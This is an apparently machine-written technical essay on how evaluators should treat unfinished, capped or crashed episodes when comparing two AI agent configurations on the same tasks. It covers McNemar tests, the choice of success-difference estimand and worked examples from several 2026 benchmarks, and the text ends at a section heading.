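# Unfinished episodes in paired comparisons of AI agents: excluding them from both conditions, and the bias that remains

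## Paired comparisons of agents and how episodes fail to finish

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action, until it submits an answer or gives up. To find out whether a change to an agent helps, evaluators usually run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare how often each succeeds. This paired comparison is simple if every run finishes, but many do not. Agents run out of time or tokens, repeat the same steps, or lose their connection when a server fails, and this often happens more under one version than the other. The evaluator can count unfinished runs as failures, drop only those runs, or drop the whole task from every version in the comparison. The last option is condition-symmetric exclusion, or pair exclusion for short. Neither term is established; statisticians call the practice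 dropping pairs with a missing member. The choice of method can change the size of the measured difference and even its sign.

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from its start until the agent stops or something stops it. A condition is one of the versions being compared, which may differ in model, prompt, tools or harness (the software that runs the model as an agent). A cap is a limit on time, steps, money or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The harness cuts off an episode when it reaches a cap. An episode is unfinished if it hit a cap, hung or was interrupted before the agent stopped on its own.

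Real benchmarks set several caps at once. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen openly downloadable models on 24 office, errand and programming tasks. Each episode was limited to 48 requests to the model, 64 tool calls, 98,304 written tokens and 22,440 seconds (a little over six hours), and ended when it reached any one of these limits.

### Same tasks, same starting states

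When two agents run on different tasks, the difference in their success rates reflects both the quality of the agents and the difficulty of the tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, the ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that the second student is better.

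The algebra is short. Write A for the score of one condition on a task, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and B for the score of the other. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is zero when the agents run on separate task sets. On shared tasks it is usually positive, because the agents tend to fail the same tasks, and the last term then reduces the noise in the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two models have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third without extra runs.

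Measured gains are often larger. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard of question-answering tests and found that the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Pairing seems to give a similar gain for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Wang found that the paired variance of two systems was close to the variance of one system alone, about half of what two separate task sets would give.

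A paired comparison depends on both conditions facing the same task. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), both systems must receive the same task state and run under the same execution and scoring setup; if any of that differs, subtracting one score from the other no longer removes the shared difficulty. Careful evaluators therefore match the starting states as well as the task descriptions. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, gave every method the same list of random seeds, and each seed fixed both the hidden starting state and the noise in the agent's observations. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested agents in a small file system, where episode *i* began with the same locked and unlocked files in every condition.

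Two runs with the same seed can still differ. In the collection by Zhu and colleagues, a handover between rented machines caused eleven episodes to run twice with the same seeds. The three repeats that stayed on one machine matched token for token. The eight that crossed between two versions of a graphics driver all diverged, and three of them ended for a different reason than the first time. So whether an episode finishes depends partly on chance. The success rate does too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was chosen. Pairing removes noise from task difficulty but not this variation between runs.

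### Counting discordant pairs

Suppose for now that every episode finishes, so that each one is a success or a failure. On *n* tasks, let *b* be the number on which only the first condition succeeded and *c* the number on which only the second did. These are the discordant pairs. On all other tasks the conditions agree, and the agreements add nothing to the difference in success rates, which is

(b − c) / n.

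The standard error follows from the same counts. Each task contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference. The mean of these contributions is (b − c)/n and the mean of their squares is (b + c)/n, so their variance is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by *n* and taking the square root gives

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

This version computes the variance by dividing by *n*. Some authors, including Miller, divide by *n* − 1, which raises the standard error by 0.25% at 200 tasks.

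*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods, DRAGO and plain zero-shot prompting, on the same 20 problems. Both are right on 7 and both are wrong on 4. DRAGO alone is right on 8, and zero-shot prompting alone is right on 1. The difference in success rates is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points, and the paired formula gives a standard error of 12.8 points. Treating the two success rates (15 of 20 and 8 of 20) as coming from separate problem sets would give 14.6 points.

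With only 20 problems, a normal approximation based on that standard error is unreliable. McNemar's exact test avoids the approximation. If the two methods were equally good, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either method, like the toss of a fair coin. The 9 discordant pairs split 8 to 1. Nine tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, with probability 20/512, or about 0.039. The calculation does not use the 11 problems on which the methods agree.

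The exact test produces fewer false alarms than its nominal level allows, sometimes far fewer. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) computed its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, the true rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided *p*-value. In the example above, this lowers the *p*-value from 0.039 to 0.021. The mid-*p* test's false-alarm rate isn't guaranteed to stay under 5%, but it did in every scenario they tried.

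A *p*-value alone does not show how few episodes a difference may rest on, so it makes sense to report *b* and *c* as well. *NeutronGym* (2026), a test of agents that design scientific instruments, reports them for this reason.

Discordant pairs need caution even when nothing is missing, because the formula and the test both treat tasks as independent draws. Zhu and colleagues compared a condition with correct information from the start against one in which the agent began with outdated information and received a correction. Over 360 pairs, 52 successes turned into failures and 20 failures into successes. They chose not to run a significance test on those counts because the pairs came from fifteen models working on the same 24 tasks.

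A discordant pair also does not prove that the change of condition affected that particular task. Two identical agents that each solve a task half the time will disagree on it in half of all paired runs. Repeats help less than one might hope. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) calculates that with three runs per condition and no true difference, the second condition still comes out behind on such a task 34% of the time. The counts *b* and *c* are therefore evidence about the average over tasks, but poor evidence about which tasks a new version broke.

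### How an episode can end

The calculations so far assumed two outcomes. A log of agent episodes contains more:

- The agent submits an answer and the grader accepts it.
- The agent submits an answer and the grader rejects it.
- The episode reaches a cap while the agent is still working.
- The agent falls into an endless loop, repeating one action or one error until a detector or a cap ends the episode.
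- Something crashes, such as the harness or the container (the sealed-off environment in which the agent works).
- The company that serves the model returns an error or stops responding.
- The agent finishes, but the grading program hangs and never returns a verdict.

Only the first two are ordinary results. The evaluator has to decide which of the others count as failures of the agent and which as missing results, and the raw log often doesn't contain enough information to decide.

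Zhu and colleagues assigned each of their 1,080 episodes one terminal reason, using a rule they had set in advance. In 823 episodes the agent submitted. Another 165 ended because the model replied with plain text where the harness expected a tool call. Among the other 92 episodes, 35 got stuck in repetition, 23 reached the cap on output tokens, 12 were cut off in the middle of a reply, 11 reached the cap on requests, and 11 ended with a tool call that the serving software could not read. No episode ended on a time limit, and none of the retained episodes ended in an infrastructure fault, meaning an interruption caused by the test equipment or a service provider rather than by the agent.

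Labels like these can mislead. One small NVIDIA model in that study ended 64 of its 72 episodes with a plain-text reply. In 60 of the 64, the text was a tool call written in a format that the serving software did not recognise. The label made the model look unable to use its tools, although it wrote most of its calls in a readable format. It used the other format only occasionally, but one such call was enough to end the episode.

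Crashes can be just as hard to attribute. When Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces the problem to memory. The cluster killed any container that exceeded its memory allocation, even briefly. With the same model, harness and tasks, 5.8% of episodes ended in an infrastructure error under strict limits, compared with 0.5% under no limit.

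Some episodes never begin, so they leave no log to classify. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure challenges.

### Why the condition affects who finishes

The change being tested often alters how long an episode takes or how many resources it uses, so it can shift the finishing rate along with the success rate. If unfinished episodes occurred at random and equally often in all conditions, they would reduce the amount of data but do little other harm.

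Agents that reason at length are the clearest case, because they are more likely to reach output limits. Mouseli and Moayedi compared agents that reason in writing before each command with agents that issue the command directly. Each reasoning reply had a budget of 4,000 tokens, which the model reached on 2.0 to 6.9% of reasoning turns. The direct agents wrote no reasoning, so the limit did not apply to them. When a reply reached the limit, the experimenters closed the reasoning and asked for the command, so the episode continued. Leaving those turns out did not change their results. A harness that stopped the episode instead would have produced unfinished episodes in the reasoning conditions only. Zhu and colleagues found during development that their output limits were truncating successful work by models that reason by default, and they raised two of the limits before the real runs began.

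Extra checks can also make an agent reach its cap before it finishes. Chattopadhayay and Halder used a classic puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent may open a door or listen for a hint that is right 85% of the time. An agent that saw only its latest observation opened a door at once and succeeded in 32 of 40 episodes. An agent given a running probability for each door listened 1.45 times on average before opening one and succeeded in 38 of 40. It averaged 2.45 calls to the model per episode, compared with one for the first agent. The cap was 20 steps, so the extra listening did no harm. Under a cap of two calls, the better agent would have left some episodes unfinished, while the worse one would have finished them all.

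A variant of the same experiment failed in the opposite way. The experimenters switched off the step that updates the probabilities after each hint, so the agent saw an identical prompt on every turn and kept listening. It was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 episodes, whereas the standard version succeeded in 21 of 25. A longer cap would not have helped in those 23 episodes, because the agent never learned anything from what it heard.

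Memory limits, like time limits, can keep episodes from finishing. On a Terminal-Bench task that requires fitting a statistical network, some models begin by installing the full set of standard Python data packages, and under a tight memory limit the container crashes during the installation. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay well below the limit. Anthropic concludes that agents with different resource budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test". The example also shows that two conditions can differ sharply in how often they crash even under the same limit.

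Slowness can also leave an episode unfinished. A harness that waits longer between steps will hit a time cap more often, even with the same model. The delay may also come from outside the comparison. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly under heavy traffic, though they did not measure the effect. In the *AGIBenchmark* runs, an operator's laptop went to sleep with its lid closed during a request. The request took 3,228 seconds, of which the model needed 811, and came within about eight minutes of the limit for a single request. If it had exceeded the limit, the log would have recorded a timeout against whichever model was running.

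### An example with 200 tasks

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator runs a baseline, A, and a slower variant, B, once each on the same 200 tasks. Each episode is a success (S), a finished failure (F), or unfinished (U). A finished failure is an episode that ended on its own without solving the task. The rows of the table give the outcome under A, and the columns give the outcome under B.

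| | B: success | B: finished failure | B: unfinished | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: success** | 70 | 8 | 12 | 90 |
| **A: finished failure** | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| **A: unfinished** | 0 | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| **Total for B** | 80 | 40 | 80 | 200 |

Both conditions succeeded on 70 tasks, and neither finished on 28. On 12 tasks A succeeded and B did not finish, but there were no tasks on which B succeeded and A did not finish. The most common difference in outcome, on 40 tasks, was that A finished with a wrong result and B did not finish.

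The counts *b* and *c* are defined for two outcomes, but this table has three. The analyst must decide how to count a U before calculating them, and the difference between the conditions depends on that decision.

Condition A had 90 successes, 80 finished failures and 30 unfinished episodes. Condition B had 80 successes, 40 finished failures and 80 unfinished episodes. Which condition is better?

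## Deciding whether an unfinished episode is a failure or a missing result

A step cap and a provider outage can leave the same gap in a results table, but they call for different treatment. If an agent is allowed 100 steps and uses them all without solving the task, the evaluator knows that it failed within the limit. If the provider's servers go down at step 12, the agent might have gone on to succeed or fail, and the evaluator can't tell which from the log. Statisticians call such a result missing because it would have existed but nobody observed it. In the 200-task example, B's 80 unfinished episodes are failures if a step cap ended them and missing results if an outage did.

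Four questions sort most cases. It helps to ask them in this order, because an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Was the environment valid? If not, the result is missing, even if the episode finished.
2. Did the agent or the equipment cause the stop? If the equipment did, the result is missing.
3. Is there a state that the grader can score? If so, the grader scores it, and a solved task may count as a success although the agent never submitted. If the agent destroyed the state itself, the episode is a failure.
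4. If a cap ended the episode with the task unsolved, is that cap part of what the comparison tests? If so, the episode is a failure. If the cap was only a safeguard, the result is missing.

### Was the environment valid?

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, tested an agent that controls a simulated robot arm and gave an unusually full list of what makes an episode invalid: the simulator fails to start, a required service is down, the task or random seed differs from the one assigned, the change under test did not load, records are missing, or a setting fixed in advance has changed. A change that did not load is easy to overlook because the episode still runs normally, but if B's new prompt never reached the model, the evaluator has run A twice.

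Several of these faults can also affect episodes that finish, so the evaluator has to check successes as well as failures. An evaluator who checks only failures will discard some failures but no successes. Evaluators are most tempted to do this for the condition that did worse than they hoped.

Zhu and colleagues used a check that doesn't depend on results. They logged two durations for each request, one from their own software and one from the model server. In every successful request but two, the durations agreed to within a minute. The two mismatches indicated that the host computer had paused, once for about 46 minutes and once for about 40 minutes. The shorter pause happened because the laptop was asleep. Neither pause pushed a request or an episode over its time limit, so they kept both episodes but left their durations out of the time comparisons.

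An environment can also be invalid for a particular task, for example because it has too little memory. The simplest test is to run a solution known to be correct. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found 28 in need of repair. In 12 of them, something outside the task, such as a software package or a public web page, had changed since release. Eight had problems with the environment, including limits too tight for the known solution, the grader or the agents. For the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, they raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the known solution needed.

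If the known solution cannot finish under a time or memory limit, an agent's failure to finish under that limit is not evidence about the agent. A limit that the known solution meets can still be too tight for an agent working sensibly, because the agent also spends time and memory finding the solution.

### Did the agent or the equipment cause the stop?

To tell whether an unfinished episode is a failure or a missing result, the log must distinguish a decision by the agent from the absence of one. The log in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) did not. Four agents each ran one company in a supply chain and decided every period how much stock to order. If the call to the model failed, the software entered an order of zero and logged a rule violation. In the first round, calls failed 22 of 288 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 8 of 288 times for GPT-6 Luna, and never for GLM 5.3 Flash.

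Amar noticed the problem and separated failed calls from real violations. The real counts were 1 for DeepSeek, 7 for GLM and 1 for Luna, using the second round for the two models she reran. Under the original logging, DeepSeek would have had at least 22 violations and Luna at least 8, so GLM would have appeared to have the fewest violations when it actually had the most. The zero orders also distorted her main measure, how strongly swings in customer demand grow as companies pass orders up the chain.

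Zhu and colleagues assign each episode one terminal reason by rule, so the counts add up to the number of episodes and nobody can move an episode between categories after seeing its score. Anything the model causes itself, from a submission to an exhausted budget, counts as model behavior. Server errors, harness errors and any stop that doesn't fit another category count as infrastructure. An unexpected error in the task's own code counts as a defect in the benchmark.

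The drawback is that one label has to cover several causes. Chen and colleagues warn that their labels record where an episode stopped and do not establish why. They label 215 of their 344 failed episodes as timeouts. The time counted in those episodes included the work of the vision tools and the simulator as well as the language model's reasoning. A timeout in a valid environment is still a failure of the whole system, but it is weaker evidence about the language model.

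Sometimes only a person reading the logs can assign the cause. In *SpatialBench*, Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 146 problems in the analysis of biological tissue data. Two Grok models made about seven formatting errors per episode, while the other models made almost none. These errors could come from the models or from an ambiguous harness. After manual inspection, Workman and colleagues attributed them to the models. The other models' success with the same instructions supports that conclusion but does not prove it, because shared software can fail with a single model. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, all fifteen models used the same serving software, and it failed to read one NVIDIA model's tool calls.

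### Is there a state to grade?

An agent that runs out of time may already have completed its task. Zhu and colleagues grade the final state of every episode that ended through the model's behavior, including those that hit a cap. In a travel task, the final state is the set of bookings that exist when the episode ends, so the agent can meet the goal without saying it has finished. If the harness has to kill an episode at the time limit and no gradable state remains, they classify the stop as infrastructure, and the result is missing.

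On SpatialBench, an unfinished episode cannot pass, because the graders check the answer that the agent submits and fail any episode without a properly formatted submission. An agent that works out the answer on its last permitted step fails because it has no step left to submit it. SpatialBench therefore penalizes finishing late more than a benchmark that grades the state of a file system or a booking system does.

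Grading unfinished work is more likely to bias the comparison after an equipment fault. Suppose the servers go down and the evaluator grades the half-finished work, counting it as a success if it passes and as missing if it does not. Interrupted episodes can then add successes but never failures, so a condition with more outages would gain more from the rule. It is safer to treat every episode interrupted by an equipment fault as missing, whatever the state of the work.

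### Is the cap part of what is being tested?

A budget is part of the test if the evaluator wants to know what an agent can do within it. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds and 100 decisions per episode in three of their four groups of tasks, and doubled both limits in the fourth, which has longer tasks. They state that these limits are stopping rules, not exclusion rules. An agent that uses up its time, tokens or tool calls in a valid environment has failed under the stated budget.

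In one of their own experiments, Chen and colleagues gave the agent a playbook, a set of instructions drawn from an earlier successful run of the same task. The agent succeeded in 4 of 30 episodes without the playbook and in 1 of 30 with it. It also took more turns and timed out more often with the playbook, so discarding timeouts as missing results would have removed some of the evidence that the playbook did harm. A difference of three successes is only weak evidence, but the mechanism is common because extra instructions usually mean extra steps.

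Dropping capped episodes can have a large effect. On SpatialBench, 119 episodes reached the 100-step cap. All of them came from the two Grok models, and all failed. Together these models ran 876 episodes, and their reported accuracies correspond to 208 successes, or 23.7%. Excluding the 119 capped episodes would raise this to 208 of 757, or 27.5%, about the same as GPT-5.1's 27.4%.

The share of failures that are timeouts also varies across harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed episodes ended in a timeout, according to Buchanan and colleagues. The share was 68% under Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% under Google's Gemini CLI. Different models ran under each, so the gap is not purely due to the harness. Still, excluding timeouts would remove a much larger share of the failures under Claude Code than under Gemini CLI.

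Other caps exist only to stop a run from going on forever. Zhu and colleagues set a time limit for this purpose and used limits on tokens and requests to constrain the agents. The slowest of their fifteen models wrote 6.9 tokens per second and would have needed about 14,200 seconds to use all its tokens. They set the time limit well above that, so that slow hardware would not usually cause tasks to fail.

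If an episode reaches a limit meant only as a safeguard, the evaluator can fairly say that the intended test never finished, and can then raise the limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that doing so can close much of the gap between two harnesses. The evaluator should decide which limits are safeguards before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to excuse a slow agent they favor by calling the time limit a safeguard.

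### How published rules differ

The rules below mostly agree about caps. They disagree about faults.

| Source | Agent exhausts a budget | Equipment fault or crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Failure | Whole pair invalid in a paired comparison; still a failure in their main score for a single agent |
| Zhu and colleagues | Result depends on the final state | One rerun; if there is still nothing to grade, a range of possible scores |
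| Workman and colleagues | Failure | Crash counts as a failure, with a flag marking it as missing |
| Amar, first version | Zero order and a rule violation | Zero order and a rule violation |

Chen and colleagues invalidate the whole pair if a fault *may* have affected one side. The evaluator need not prove that the fault changed the result, which is often impossible. But "may" leaves room for judgment, and a strict reader of the logs could find something suspicious in a great many pairs.

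Chen and colleagues' main score covers one agent on 40 tasks with 10 random seeds each, so it has no pairs. Three of the 400 episodes lost their results to a simulator fault. They had committed in advance to counting every episode launched, so the score counts these three as failures, giving 56 successes in 400 episodes, or 14.0%. They also report the rate without the three, 56 of 397 or 14.1%, but only as a diagnostic.

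Workman and colleagues call it "conservative" to count crashes as failures. That is right for a single agent's score, which the rule can only lower, but in a comparison the rule favors whichever condition crashed less. Suppose two identical agents would each solve half of their tasks without crashes, and crashes strike at random in 5.8% of one agent's episodes and 0.5% of the other's, the rates Anthropic measured under its strictest and loosest memory settings. Counting crashes as failures gives success rates of 47.1% and 49.75%, a difference of 2.65 percentage points caused entirely by the equipment. If the old version of an agent crashes more than the new one, the rule exaggerates the improvement.

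### Hard cases

*The agent's own output triggers a provider error.* After the first round, Amar raised DeepSeek's output limit from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens per call and made other changes to the runner, and failed calls fell from 22 to 7. In each of the remaining seven, the model used all 12,000 tokens on reasoning that the provider does not show, and returned no visible text. The harness receives an empty response, much as it would if the service had broken down, but the token count shows that the model reached its limit. Under a stated output limit, these calls are failures of the agent. The prompts were short and ordinary, so Amar doubts that a larger limit would help.

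Other errors of this kind are harder to classify. A provider may cut any connection that stays open for more than ten minutes, so only an agent that writes very long replies will trigger the error. If the cutoff is a known property of the service, the evaluator can treat it like any other cap and ask whether it is part of the test. If the service drops connections at random, the result is missing, but a long reply is still more likely to be cut off than a short one. Either way, a verbose condition will tend to have more of these errors than a terse one.

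*A rate limit hits only one condition.* Luna's eight failed calls in the first round came from a limit of 20 requests per minute on the account. These failures disappeared once the software kept its requests within the limit. The model's decisions didn't cause them, so they were missing results. But a condition can determine whether an agent exceeds such a limit. For example, if an evaluator runs five episodes at once, agent A might make three calls per minute in each, for a total of 15, and stay under the limit. If agent B makes five per minute in each, its total is 25, which exceeds the limit.

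Counting B's lost episodes as failures would be unfair, since the limit is on the evaluator's account. Dropping only those episodes is no better, because they may well come from the tasks that required the most work from B. The best remedy is to configure the software, before the comparison starts, to wait when it reaches the limit. If B will face the same limit in everyday use, and the comparison is meant to reflect that use, then the limit is a cap and the lost episodes count as failures.

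*The agent's code hangs the grader.* An agent submits a program with an endless loop, and the tests never return a verdict. The evaluator can grade the submission again, along with a known correct solution, without running a new episode. If the known solution passes promptly and the submission hangs again, the submission caused the hang and the episode is a failure. If the known solution also hangs, the grader is broken and the verdict is missing for every condition that used that grader.

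When Buchanan and colleagues applied their audit to another collection of tasks, human reviewers found a grader that ran the agent's program twice, which can double the time a slow program needs. Several tasks also rejected their own correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by running model-written code in a separate process with its own time limits.

*The server cannot read the agent's tool call.* Calling this a failure and calling it a missing result are both defensible. Anyone who uses that NVIDIA model with that version of the serving software will get the same failures, so they are real results for the combination. But they are weak evidence of what the model could do with software that reads its format. When neither label is clearly right, calculating the result both ways is more honest than confidently choosing one. Zhu and colleagues kept the failures, as their rule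 required, and planned a second version of the pooled comparisons without this model.

*The agent stops to ask for help.* In 66 of the 344 failures in the robot study, the agent asked for human help when no one was there. The agent ended these episodes itself, so they are finished failures. Chen and colleagues distinguish a safe stop from an unexplained one, but do not count a safe stop as a success. Someone planning to deploy the robot with a supervisor standing by might reasonably want a different test.

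### When "infrastructure" hides an effect of the condition

Chen and colleagues lost three episodes to simulator faults. Labelling these as equipment faults is correct but can mislead, because the faults could only affect episodes that ran long. The simulator closed each session after about 1,800 seconds. Three groups of tasks had a time limit of 1,800 seconds, so their episodes would normally end before the session did. The fourth group had a limit of 3,600 seconds, and all three faults occurred there.

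If a fast agent and a slow one were compared on that simulator, the slow agent would lose more episodes, and every loss would be recorded in the log as an infrastructure fault. Across the whole study, successful episodes took 1,045 seconds on average and failed ones took 1,867, so a fault that strikes after half an hour mostly removes episodes that would have failed. Dropping those episodes from the slow agent's results alone would make it look better than it is.

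The evaluator can first count faults separately for each condition. In a paired comparison, McNemar's test can be applied to whether each episode finished instead of whether it succeeded. In the 200-task example, A alone was unfinished on 2 tasks and B alone on 52. If the condition had no influence on finishing, the probability of a split this uneven would be less than one in a trillion. The same test can be applied to infrastructure faults alone.

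A non-significant result from this test offers little reassurance when faults are rare. If one condition has five faults and the other has none, the exact *p*-value is 0.0625. The smallest split that gives a value below 0.05 is six to zero. With three faults in 400 episodes, no split could be significant, so the evaluator has to look at what the faults have in common.

Faults often share a stopping point. DeepSeek's seven failures all stopped at exactly 12,000 tokens, and the simulator's sessions all expired at about 1,800 seconds. A cluster of faults at a round number suggests a hidden cap, which favors conditions that work quickly or write little. Plotting faults against running time, number of calls and output length takes a few minutes and will expose most hidden caps. Faults that cluster at one time of day point instead to an outage, which can still distort the comparison if the evaluator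 ran all of A on Monday and all of B on Tuesday.

The label may also be biased. A developer who hopes that B will win can easily attribute B's failures to infrastructure problems and A's to reasoning errors. The remedy is to classify blind, so that whoever assigns the causes sees the log but not the name of the condition or the grader's verdict. Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they tested their benchmark before the main study. They ran a model from outside the study on every task and searched the logs for defects in the task code without looking at the scores.

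Blinding reviewers to the condition is imperfect for agents, because reviewers can recognize a slow, verbose condition from its log even when its name is hidden. This is a good reason to classify as many episodes as possible with a fixed rule and leave only the rest to people.

Careful reviewers also disagree about causes. Buchanan and colleagues had two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, assign a defect category or "no defect" to each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cheaper models reached 0.55 to 0.77 when they only had to say whether a task was defective, but only 0.21 to 0.41 when they had to say whether something outside the task had changed. For that category, Buchanan and colleagues rerun the known solution instead of relying on anyone's reading of the evidence.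 These labels describe tasks, not episodes, but there is little reason to expect the causes of a crashed episode to be easier to judge.

Finding faults in one condition does not prove that they explain the result. In an early draft, Amar attributed odd results from Luna's first round to failed calls. She then looked at the games in which a fire interrupts the supply chain. Luna had no failed calls in those games in either round, but the results still differed greatly between two runs with the same seeds. In one game, the variance of the factory's orders was 6.9 times that of customer demand in the first run and 113.4 times in the second. The failed calls needed correcting, but much of what she had blamed on them was ordinary variation between runs.

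## Choosing which success difference to estimate

Suppose everyone agrees from the log that a step cap ended all 110 unfinished episodes in the 200-task example. The evaluator can still choose between at least four success differences. Each is a separate estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate, and answers a different question. In the table, finished episodes include successes and finished failures, and differences are in percentage points.

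| Difference | Question | B | A | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-launched | Which condition solves more tasks under this cap? | 80/200 = 40.0% | 90/200 = 45.0% | −5.0 |
| Own-finished | Whose finished episodes are more often successes? | 80/120 = 66.7% | 90/170 = 52.9% | +13.7 |
| Both-finished | Which condition does better on the tasks that both finished? | 80/118 = 67.8% | 78/118 = 66.1% | +1.7 |
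| No-cap | Which condition would solve more tasks if no cap cut it off? | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The all-launched difference counts every unfinished episode as a failure. The own-finished difference comes from one-sided exclusion, in which each condition drops only its own unfinished episodes. The both-finished difference comes from pair exclusion, and it is higher than the all-launched difference because it discards the 12 tasks that A solved and B did not finish. The evaluator cannot calculate the no-cap difference from these episodes because nobody saw what the agents would have done with more steps.

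So B is 5 points worse than A, or nearly 14 points better, or about the same, and the arithmetic is correct each time.

### One-sided exclusion compares different tasks

The own-finished difference is unlike the others because it compares success rates on different sets of tasks. A finished 170 tasks and B finished 120, but only 118 were finished by both. A's success rate therefore includes 52 tasks that B never finished. These were hard tasks, of which A solved 12 (23%), compared with 78 of the 118 shared tasks (66%). Excluding them would raise A's rate from 52.9% to 66.1% and remove nearly all of B's lead.

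Excluding each condition's unfinished episodes from that condition alone undoes the pairing, because the two success rates no longer cover the same tasks. Wang compares this to letting each student strike out the questions they left blank before the teacher calculates their percentage.

The method also raises an agent's success rate if it hangs instead of giving a wrong result. If B had hung on each of the 40 tasks where it gave a wrong result, its own-finished success rate would be 80 out of 80, but it would have solved no additional tasks and the all-launched difference would still be −5.0.

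How much the choice of difference matters depends on how many episodes are unfinished. *SkillsBench* (2026) compares agents with and without "skills", which are packages of written instructions for a type of task, over 4,698 episodes per condition. Agents solved 31.3% of tasks without skills and 47.7% with them. The main results count episodes that ended without a score as zero; these were 0.6% and 1.0% of episodes, respectively. The all-launched difference is 16.4 points, and dropping the unscored episodes from each condition separately would give about 16.7, so the choice has little effect on this comparison.

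Unscored episodes can be more common than this. For a breakdown of Terminal-Bench results by agent, Buchanan and colleagues removed the trials that ended in infrastructure errors, roughly 27% of the total. With that many missing, a ranking based on the remaining trials could depend substantially on which trials each agent lost.

Comparisons often still exclude some unfinished episodes from one condition only. *Group of Skills* (2026) counts timeouts as failures but averages each method's score over its own valid runs, so an infrastructure fault removes a run from one method only. This doesn't bias the comparison if the faults occur at random, but it does if they occur mostly in long episodes, as they did in the robot simulator.

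### EvoX and Pi

A recent comparison of harnesses shows how far the overall and own-finished results can diverge. In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran six harnesses, including their own, EvoX, with the same six models on 132 tasks from five benchmarks. This gave 792 pairs of one task and one model. Their main comparison uses only the 691 pairs with a valid result under all six harnesses, so it applies pair exclusion to invalid trials. They counted failures that they could attribute to the agent as failures.

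They also report how the episodes ended. A nonzero exit means that the harness program returned an error code.

| Harness | Success on all 691 pairs | Normal completions | Success among these | Nonzero exits | Timeouts | Cost caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 56.2% | 507 | 73.6% | 117 | 53 | 14 |
| Pi | 55.9% | 552 | 66.1% | 5 | 113 | 20 |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 505 | 68.1% | 111 | 35 | 40 |
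| Hermes | 54.4% | 511 | 70.6% | 159 | 2 | 19 |
| Prime Agent | 50.4% | 482 | 68.5% | 119 | 72 | 18 |
| Codex | 49.6% | 483 | 68.1% | 144 | 50 | 14 |

On all 691 pairs, EvoX and Pi are practically tied, with success percentages that correspond to 388 and 386 successes. Among normal completions, EvoX leads by more than seven percentage points and Pi falls from second place to last.

Most of that gap comes from how the two harnesses end their failures. EvoX failed on 303 pairs and Pi on 305, but EvoX completed normally in 134 of its failures and Pi in 187. Only these failures lower the success rate among normal completions. If Pi had returned an error code in 53 of its 187, its rate would have been 73.1%, almost the same as EvoX's, even though it would have solved the same tasks.

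Among finished episodes, EvoX has a success rate of 73.6%, against an average of 68.3% for the other five harnesses. This doesn't show that EvoX handles a given task better, because each harness's rate covers a different set of pairs. Zhang and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign that EvoX's performance does not simply come from finishing more often, and EvoX indeed does not finish unusually often.

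"Normal completion" is also narrower than "finished" as defined earlier. It excludes every nonzero exit, even though a program can return an error code after the agent has ended the episode itself. It also excludes episodes stopped by a cost cap even if the work passed the tests, which happened 12 times for EvoX and 18 times for Pi. Pi's total of 386 successes is possible only if the overall rate counts most of those 18 as successes. So the two success columns differ both in which episodes they include and in what they count as a success.

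The both-finished difference would show whether EvoX does better on the same pairs, but it requires a cross-table like the one in the 200-task example. The published totals show only that EvoX and Pi both completed normally on between 368 and 507 pairs.

### Five strategies from clinical trials

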